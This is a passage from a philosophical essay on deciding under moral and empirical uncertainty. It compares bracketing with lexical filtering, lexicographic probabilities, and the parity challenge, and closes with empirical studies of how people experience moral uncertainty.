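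She could ignore the stakes and always use the smallest set when the larger ones didn't settle the choice. This would work like lexical filtering, but with confidence replacing the order of values. Her choice would depend on where the smallest set was centred. If its far-future differences ran from −205 to −195 instead, the gap would run from −174.5 to −165.5 and she should choose B. Hill's framework takes the person's confidence as given, so it can represent a preference for one centre over another but cannot justify it.

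Lappalainen raises a further difficulty, which also applies to Gärdenfors and Sahlin. Each distribution covers everything the person has beliefs about, whether her evidence is good or she is guessing, so if she sets aside a distribution, she sets aside beliefs of both kinds. Ranking distributions therefore does not rank the parts of her beliefs by how well founded they are, and it would not give her the empirical units that Buhler's question requires.

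### Empirical hypotheses in lexical order

Some theories put empirical possibilities in a lexical order. Blume and colleagues describe one by David Kelsey for people who can say which possibilities are more likely than others but cannot give them probabilities. Under his lex-likelihood rule, a person orders the states of the world by how likely she thinks they are. She compares two options in the most likely state, and considers the second most likely only if the options are equally good in the first.

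Those judgements depend on what she counts as a state. Suppose the wash-out hypothesis has a probability of 10 percent, and the other 90 percent is spread almost evenly over twenty ways the effects could last, at about 4.5 percent each. The wash-out hypothesis is then the most likely state, and she should choose A. But if she divides that hypothesis into three equally likely states, according to how quickly the effects fade, each has a probability of about 3.3 percent. One of the lasting possibilities is now the most likely state, and if it involves a loss, she should choose B.

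A more general theory uses lexicographic probability systems. Blume and colleagues define such a system as a list of probability distributions, p₁ to p_K, used with a single utility function. Each option gets a vector of expected values:

(EV of A on p₁, EV of A on p₂, …, EV of A on p_K)

The person compares these vectors as in Melvin Hausner's representation of lexically ordered values, but here the probabilities vary from one entry to the next and the values stay the same. In Blume and colleagues' version, every possible state must have a positive probability in at least one distribution, so the person never dismisses a possibility completely.

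Game theorists use these systems to represent what a player believes about moves she does not expect. Suppose a player is certain that her opponent will cooperate. Two of her strategies do equally well if he cooperates, but one does much better if he betrays her. With a single distribution, she would give betrayal a probability of 0 and have no reason to prefer the safer strategy. A second distribution that covers betrayal gives her a reason to choose it, because the two strategies are tied under the first. She can also use the second distribution to update her beliefs if he does betray her, when the usual formula for conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

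Such a system can treat the wash-out hypothesis as a separate unit. The first distribution would cover the possibilities where the effects last, and the second those where they fade. If A and B had exactly the same expected value on the first, the person would move to the second and choose A. Ordering empirical hypotheses lexically is at least coherent, but the theory allows the move to the second distribution only after an exact tie. So someone with vague beliefs about lasting effects would need a set of distributions in the first position, and a principle like Lappalainen's for moving to the second position when the comparison in the first is indeterminate.

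The order can also come from the person's preferences rather than from a modeller's choice of units. Roger Myerson's earlier theory gave people a separate set of preferences for each event they might learn about, as well as overall preferences. Blume and colleagues favour a more economical approach, which derives both the hierarchy and the conditional preferences from a single ranking of options. As with values, the crucial step is to weaken the continuity axiom, so that a person may refuse any loss on one hypothesis, however large the gain on another.

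Her preferences do not always determine every distribution on the list. If she replaced p₂ with an equal mixture of p₁ and p₂, her choices would stay the same, because p₂ matters only when the options tie on p₁, and the mixture then favours the same option as p₂. Her preferences do determine every distribution if each possible state has a positive probability under only one of them. The system then divides the possibilities into non-overlapping groups, as it does with fading and lasting effects.

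A person can find out whether she has such a division by comparing bets. Suppose one bet pays 1 point of value if her action's effects last, and another pays 1,000 points if they fade. If she ranks the lasting possibilities lexically first, she must prefer the first bet, however large the second prize is. But if she judges bets by expected value and has 10 percent credence in the wash-out hypothesis, she values the first bet at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so she should take the second. Putting the wash-out hypothesis first would not help, because she would then have to refuse any prize that depended on the effects lasting, even though she thinks they probably will. Lexicographic probabilities can therefore represent someone who regards one hypothesis as infinitely less likely than the other, but not the person in Buhler's example, who gives them credences of 10 and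 90 percent.

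## Judging whether normative and empirical divisions are on a par

Someone who has 10 percent credence in the wash-out hypothesis and judges options by expected value can't treat that hypothesis as a separate unit. Yet bracketing and lexical filtering let her decide based on part of what she values. Jim Buhler raised the parity challenge to both proposals, and their authors answered it differently.

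### A division that is already there

Buhler asked DiGiovanni to imagine someone who is sure of her principles for forming beliefs but unsure whether near-term or long-term effects dominate given her evidence. To make the near-term answer more plausible, he suggested she might learn that we probably live in a simulation that will shut down in a hundred years.

Suppose she is 90 percent confident that the simulation will end, in which case A is better than B by 10. If it continues, the difference ranges from −990 to +1010. The expected difference then ranges from 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−990) = −90 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1010 = +110, so she has no verdict. Yet under bracketing, a normative view that ignores the far future can settle the same choice with a weight of only 0.1. Buhler found it a bit arbitrary that bracketing allows this for normative views but not for empirical possibilities. DiGiovanni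 agreed that it is fair to be somewhat suspicious of giving normative views a special status. He still favoured doing so, because reasoning about normative uncertainty consists of comparing views, but he thought the question needed more work.

Lappalainen conceded less because the claim behind lexical filtering is smaller. The method uses only the divisions that already exist where a person refuses to trade, so someone who refuses no trades has no units. Lappalainen would also be happy to use a division of empirical possibilities if someone found a unique and meaningful one.

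This reply protects filtering from the redescriptions that cause problems for bracketing. Elena was choosing whether to leak a product's flaw to the press. Under bracketing, she had to leak it when she listed four views but could leak it or not when she listed two. All her views were on a common scale, so they form a single rank with a gap of −1 to 92 however she lists them, and filtering permits either choice.

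But filtering gives no guidance to Elena or to the person who divides her weight between a clueless view and a near-term view on a common scale. Like Elena, that person has one rank, with a gap of −890 to +910. Lappalainen's reply therefore defends only the units of people who have lexical breaks.

### Weights merge values too

Lappalainen's case against treating the wash-out hypothesis as a unit was that a numerical credence merges it with its rival. The same reasoning applies to values, although Lappalainen doesn't draw this conclusion. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.1 to a near-term view and 0.9 to an impartial one, and both measure choiceworthiness on the same scale. We can then write her outlook as a single utility function:

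u = 0.1 × u(near-term) + 0.9 × u(impartial)

If a person who gives a hypothesis 10 percent credence has no separate hypothesis to move to, then a person who gives a view 10 percent weight has no separate view to move to either. On this reasoning, something is a unit if the person ranks it without giving it a weight, whether it concerns facts or values.

| | With weights | In an order, without weights |
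|---|---|---|
| **Empirical possibilities** | 10 percent credence in the wash-out hypothesis: merged | Lexicographic probabilities: separate |
| **Values** | 10 percent weight on a near-term view: merged | Lexical ranks: separate |

This is awkward for bracketing, which gives views weights but also treats them as separate. Its defenders can reply that weighting views doesn't merge them, since a decision rule need not add up everything that has a weight. But the same is true of credences in empirical hypotheses, so defenders would still need another reason to bracket over views and not over hypotheses.

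It is less awkward for Lappalainen, because order without weights seems more common among values. Many people say they would never trade a life for any number of headaches, but hardly anyone thinks that the effects of their actions are infinitely less likely to fade than to last. This difference is real, but it is only a difference in the outlooks people happen to have. Someone who did regard one hypothesis as infinitely less likely than another would have empirical units on the same terms.

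Lexical ranks also order values that a person already holds. They don't represent uncertainty about which order is right, and if she is uncertain about that, weights return. The council choosing a bridge ranked welfare above beauty, so it preferred an arched bridge, worth (100, 9), to a grand one, worth (99.9, 500). Suppose it now has 1 percent credence that beauty comes first, and counts a unit of the top value as equally important on either order. The expected value at the top rank is then

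- arched bridge: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 9 = 99.09
- grand bridge: 0.99 × 99.9 + 0.01 × 500 = 103.901

The grand bridge now wins. A 1 percent doubt about the order has replaced the lexical break with an exchange rate of 99 units of beauty to one of welfare. The council could avoid this by denying that the two orders share a scale, but it would then need another way to combine them. Following the more probable order would keep the break but would bring in the counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory. Someone with nine ranks, as Lappalainen reports having, has 362,880 possible orders to consider.

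Lappalainen could answer that the ranks describe what a person cares about, so there is no further moral truth for her to be uncertain about. But then whether she would really refuse every trade of welfare for beauty is an empirical question about her psychology, and she could be wrong about the answer. Her supposedly normative units would depend on a fact about the world that she might be only 99 percent sure of.

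### Two descriptions of the same second rank

Even a person who is certain of her lexical order may be able to describe it in more than one way. For example, the council choosing between flood barriers A and B ranks welfare above beauty. Suppose we replace its second value, beauty, with beauty plus three times welfare.

If the council has a single probability distribution, this changes none of its choices. When two barriers differ in expected welfare, the council chooses by the first rank, as before. When they tie, the new second value adds the same amount to both, so the council still chooses the more beautiful one. Using any other multiple of welfare, positive or negative, would also leave its choices unchanged. The council's refusals to trade therefore show where the break is, but not which of these quantities lies below it.

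With two distributions, the choice of description matters.

| A minus B | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | +3 | −2 |
| Beauty | +1 | +4 |
| Beauty plus 3 × welfare | 1 + 9 = +10 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

On the original description, beauty settles the choice, so the council must build A. On the new one, both ranks are indeterminate, so the council may build either. Lappalainen doesn't discuss this problem, which arises because the filter moves to the second rank when the first is indeterminate as well as when it is tied.

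For a choice between two options with two ranks, redescription can remove a verdict but can't reverse it. Write g₁ for A's lead on welfare and g₂ for its lead on beauty. If welfare determinately favours one option, the filter never uses the second rank to compare them. If the options tie on welfare on every distribution, g₁ is always 0 and adding a multiple of it changes nothing. That leaves the case where welfare is indeterminate and beauty favours A, so that g₂ is never negative. The new second-rank lead is

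g₂ + k × g₁

where k is the multiple. Because welfare is indeterminate, g₁ is positive on at least one distribution and negative on at least one other. If k is positive, A's new lead is positive wherever g₁ is positive. If k is negative, it is positive wherever g₁ is negative. Either way, A stays ahead on some distribution, so B can't be determinately better.

Adding a third rank removes this protection. Suppose the council's third priority, after beauty, is using local stone, and B uses more of it. On the original description, the council builds A without considering the stone. On the new one, both barriers survive the second rank, so the council must build B.

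SLD, the rule that moves down a rank only after an exact tie, is unaffected. It uses the second value only when g₁ is 0 on every distribution, and k × 0 is 0 for any k. It permits either barrier on both descriptions.

The natural reply is that people care about beauty but not about "beauty plus three times welfare". Tarsney's approach to moral uncertainty offers some support for identifying values in this way. On this approach, a theory's content includes both its value assignments and the claims that justify or explain them. Two utility functions could then produce the same choices and still represent different values, because their justifications or explanations differ.

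This reply is convincing for the barriers. But it identifies the unit below the break partly by its content, so the refusal to trade is no longer enough, and a defender of bracketing also used content to try to rule out contrived groups of views. Content can also be unclear in ordinary cases. Suppose someone ranks virtue just below welfare, like a utilitarian in one of Lappalainen's examples. If she counts generosity as a virtue and measures it by how much she expects an act to help people, she has already put a multiple of welfare into her second rank, which she hasn't done if she thinks of virtue mainly as honesty and courage. Both ideas of virtue are familiar, and the filter could produce a verdict for only one of them.

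Lexicographic probabilities leave a similar freedom below their first entry, so ranked values are no more precisely fixed than ranked possibilities.

One possible repair doesn't appeal to content. The council could also consider every mixture of its two distributions, and consult beauty only on the mixture where welfare is tied. With a weight of 0.4 on the first distribution and 0.6 on the second, A's lead on welfare is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0. Its lead at the second rank is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 on the original description and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8 on the new one, so the council builds A on both descriptions.

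The repair makes the rule less cautious. If A's lead on beauty itself were +10 on one distribution and −2 on the other, the council would have to build A even though it might be the uglier barrier. The repair also does not remove the cycle among the three reservoir designs.

### Where the normative side ends

The parity challenge assumes a boundary between the normative and empirical parts of an outlook. Normative views in DiGiovanni's sense include principles for forming beliefs, so some disagreements about what to expect from the world count as normative.

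Imagine two donors choosing between A and B. The first gives a weight of 0.1 to the principle that we should expect an action's effects to fade unless we have specific evidence that they will last. The second rejects that principle but thinks her evidence supports a 10 percent chance that the effects will fade. For both donors, the value of A minus the value of B is +10 with a weight of 0.1, and ranges from −990 to +1010 with a weight of 0.9. Under bracketing, the first donor should choose A, because she can set aside the rest of her outlook as a separate normative view. The second donor gets no verdict, because her division is between empirical possibilities.

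DiGiovanni doubts that any well-motivated principle would support the first donor's near-term view. If he is right, few people are like her. But that doesn't explain why the source of the 10 percent should make such a difference.

Sepielli offers a possible explanation in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*. On one account, evidence works by dividing up the ways the world could be and ruling some of them out. A rain gauge, for example, rules out possibilities in which last night was dry. But philosophers usually take basic moral claims to be necessary, which means they are true in every possibility or in none. Sepielli notes that evidence of this kind can't bear on such claims, because ruling out some possibilities doesn't change whether the claims are true in the rest.

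This is a difference in kind, and it may explain why empirical hypotheses are so easy to divide. "The effects last" covers a range of possibilities, which we can always split into smaller ranges, so the account allows too many empirical divisions. But it allows hardly any normative ones, and it doesn't support any particular division of normative views. If a true moral theory holds in every possibility and a false one in none, then all false theories cover the same possibilities. The account then gives us no way to distinguish utilitarianism from virtue ethics if both are false, let alone to decide whether two versions of virtue ethics are one view or two.

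Sepielli proposes that moral claims can have intermediate epistemic probabilities, the kind people express when they say that a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. Suppose someone doubts whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, and one objection is the doctrine of double effect, on which it matters morally whether a harm is intended or merely foreseen. If that doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that she should push him, but not certain, because there may be some other objection.

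Sepielli admits that such probabilities are harder to explain for morality. To give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, we leave out facts we can't yet know, such as how it will land. Basic moral truths all seem equally open to reflection, so it is unclear which ones to leave out. He thinks some are plausibly harder to discover than others. If so, moral claims can have weights much as factual claims do, and the difference in evidence is no reason to combine those weights differently.

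Normative and empirical uncertainty can also depend on each other. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski criticises the assumption that uncertainty about moral theories is "quarantined" from uncertainty about facts. He imagines a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she thinks worthiest. He would expect to find her at the homeless shelter if he became convinced that relieving poverty matters most, and plotting with the local communists if he became convinced that a workers' revolution does.

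Podgorski's main example shows that this can affect what someone should do. Heloise has equal credence in two theories of value. She receives a box containing one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip, and opening the box will release it.

| Value of releasing it | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Azzip | +1 | −2 |
| Buzzip | −2 | +1 |

In one version, an angel brings Heloise the box and tells her that opening it will have a very good result. In the other, a devil brings it and tells her that the result will be very bad. Heloise knows that both are honest and understand perfectly what is good. She should obviously open the angel's box and leave the devil's closed. Yet in both versions she has 50 percent credence in each theory and 50 percent credence that the box holds an azzip. On a standard calculation, opening either box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on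 each theory, which would mean she should leave both closed.

Podgorski's solution is to evaluate each theory using the credences Heloise would have if that theory were true. If Theory A is true, the angel's box must contain an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip. On both theories, opening the angel's box is therefore worth +1 and opening the devil's box is worth −2.

He uses the example against philosophers like Elizabeth Harman, who think that only factual uncertainty affects what people should do. He thinks their best reply is that decent people care about things like happiness and suffering themselves, and not about goodness as such. But this implies that Heloise should worry about what is in the box and ignore her knowledge that opening it would be good whichever theory is true, which is hard to accept.

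The example also matters for anyone who decides by only some of her views. If Heloise set aside Theory B and acted on Theory A alone, but kept her overall credence of 50 percent that the angel's box contains an azzip, she would leave the box closed. To get the right answer, she has to use the credence of 100 percent that goes with Theory A. Setting aside a normative view therefore also means setting aside the factual beliefs that go with it.

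The angel example is unrealistic, but the same dependence can affect beliefs about the far future, where clueless views have trouble. Someone who expects later generations to be morally wiser has some reason to think they will treat animals well if animals matter a great deal, and less reason to think so if animals don't matter.

In lexical filtering, every rank uses the same set of distributions. This is harmless as long as the person is certain of her values, because she then has no moral uncertainty on which her factual beliefs could depend. If she were unsure which value came first, she might need a different set for each possibility.

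### Whether people separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Normative units might deserve special treatment if people experience uncertainty about values as distinct from uncertainty about facts. Theisen and Germar (2024) tested whether they do in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?* The full results are in Theisen's doctoral thesis (2024), *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*.

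In the first study, 265 people each described a situation in which they were unsure what was morally right. They then rated possible sources of their doubt, such as lacking important information or having moral views that conflicted. The ratings fell into three reliable groups, two about facts (missing information and unclear consequences) and one about values.

In the second study, 402 people each judged eight scenarios about an oil ship in distress or a company facing public criticism. The researchers varied whether the scenario contained uncertain information and whether it contained a conflict of values. In the simplest company scenario, one climate policy was known to be 45 percent effective and another 15 percent. In another scenario, one policy was only thought to be 40 percent effective, while the other was still known to be 15 percent effective. To create a conflict of values, the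 researchers replaced one of the climate policies with a policy on workplace safety.

The same three groups appeared again, but people's reported uncertainty about facts and about values had a correlation of 0.78. When the researchers controlled for how certain people were overall, the correlation fell to 0.49. The next table shows how much each change to a scenario raised the two scores when the other change was absent.

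| | Factual score | Normative score | Factual score, controlling for overall certainty | Normative score, controlling for overall certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful information | +1.32 | +1.35 | +0.33 | +0.24 |
| Conflict of values | +0.84 | +1.57 | −0.07 | +0.56 |

The last row is good evidence for a distinction. Once the researchers controlled for overall certainty, a conflict of values raised the normative score and had no clear effect on the factual one. The evidence from doubtful information is weaker, because doubtful information raised both scores by about the same amount before that adjustment. In scenarios that already contained a conflict of values, it raised the factual score by only 0.01. The adjusted figures warrant some caution, because the changes to the scenarios also affected overall certainty.

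Theisen concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are separate psychological states. Even if they are, it doesn't follow that people should treat them differently when deciding. A patient can distinguish the pain of an operation from its cost and still have to weigh one against the other.

The studies also don't support any particular normative units. If statistical groupings of this kind fixed the units, there would be two for facts and only one for values. Two further groups of statements about morality appeared in the first study, but the researchers dropped them because their reliability fell just below the cut-off of 0.7. Most participants also described conflicts between values they already held, and Theisen acknowledges that the findings are less informative about uncertainty between distinct moral claims, which is the kind a person has when she divides her credence between rival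 normative views.

In two further studies, Theisen asked people what it means to be uncertain about a moral question. Few thought of it as uncertainty about an objective moral fact. In the second study, people described it in more than two thirds of cases as uncertainty about their own values or those of their culture. Lappalainen treats ranks as values a person holds, and these results fit that view better than one based on credences in rival theories. However, DiGiovanni also allows weights to represent importance within a single outlook.

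A study by Theisen and James Andow bears on Harman's claim that false moral beliefs don't excuse wrongdoing. The 251 participants judged wrongdoers and then learned that the wrongdoers had sincerely believed their actions were right. Overall, learning this did not reduce the blame they assigned. But the experiment had no matching condition in which the wrongdoer was mistaken about the facts, so it doesn't measure how differently people treat moral and factual ignorance.

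None of these studies tested for lexical breaks. The closest evidence in the thesis is its account of experiments by Guzmán and colleagues on dilemmas in which some people must be sacrificed to save others. Participants often chose a compromise between sacrificing nobody and saving as many as possible when one was available, and they adjusted their choices to the numbers at stake. Theisen points out that they may have thought the compromise was right or been unsure which extreme was right. People who thought it right were trading the two values against each other, so they had no lexical break between them. People who were unsure may have been weighing rival views, and lexical rankings cannot include weights.
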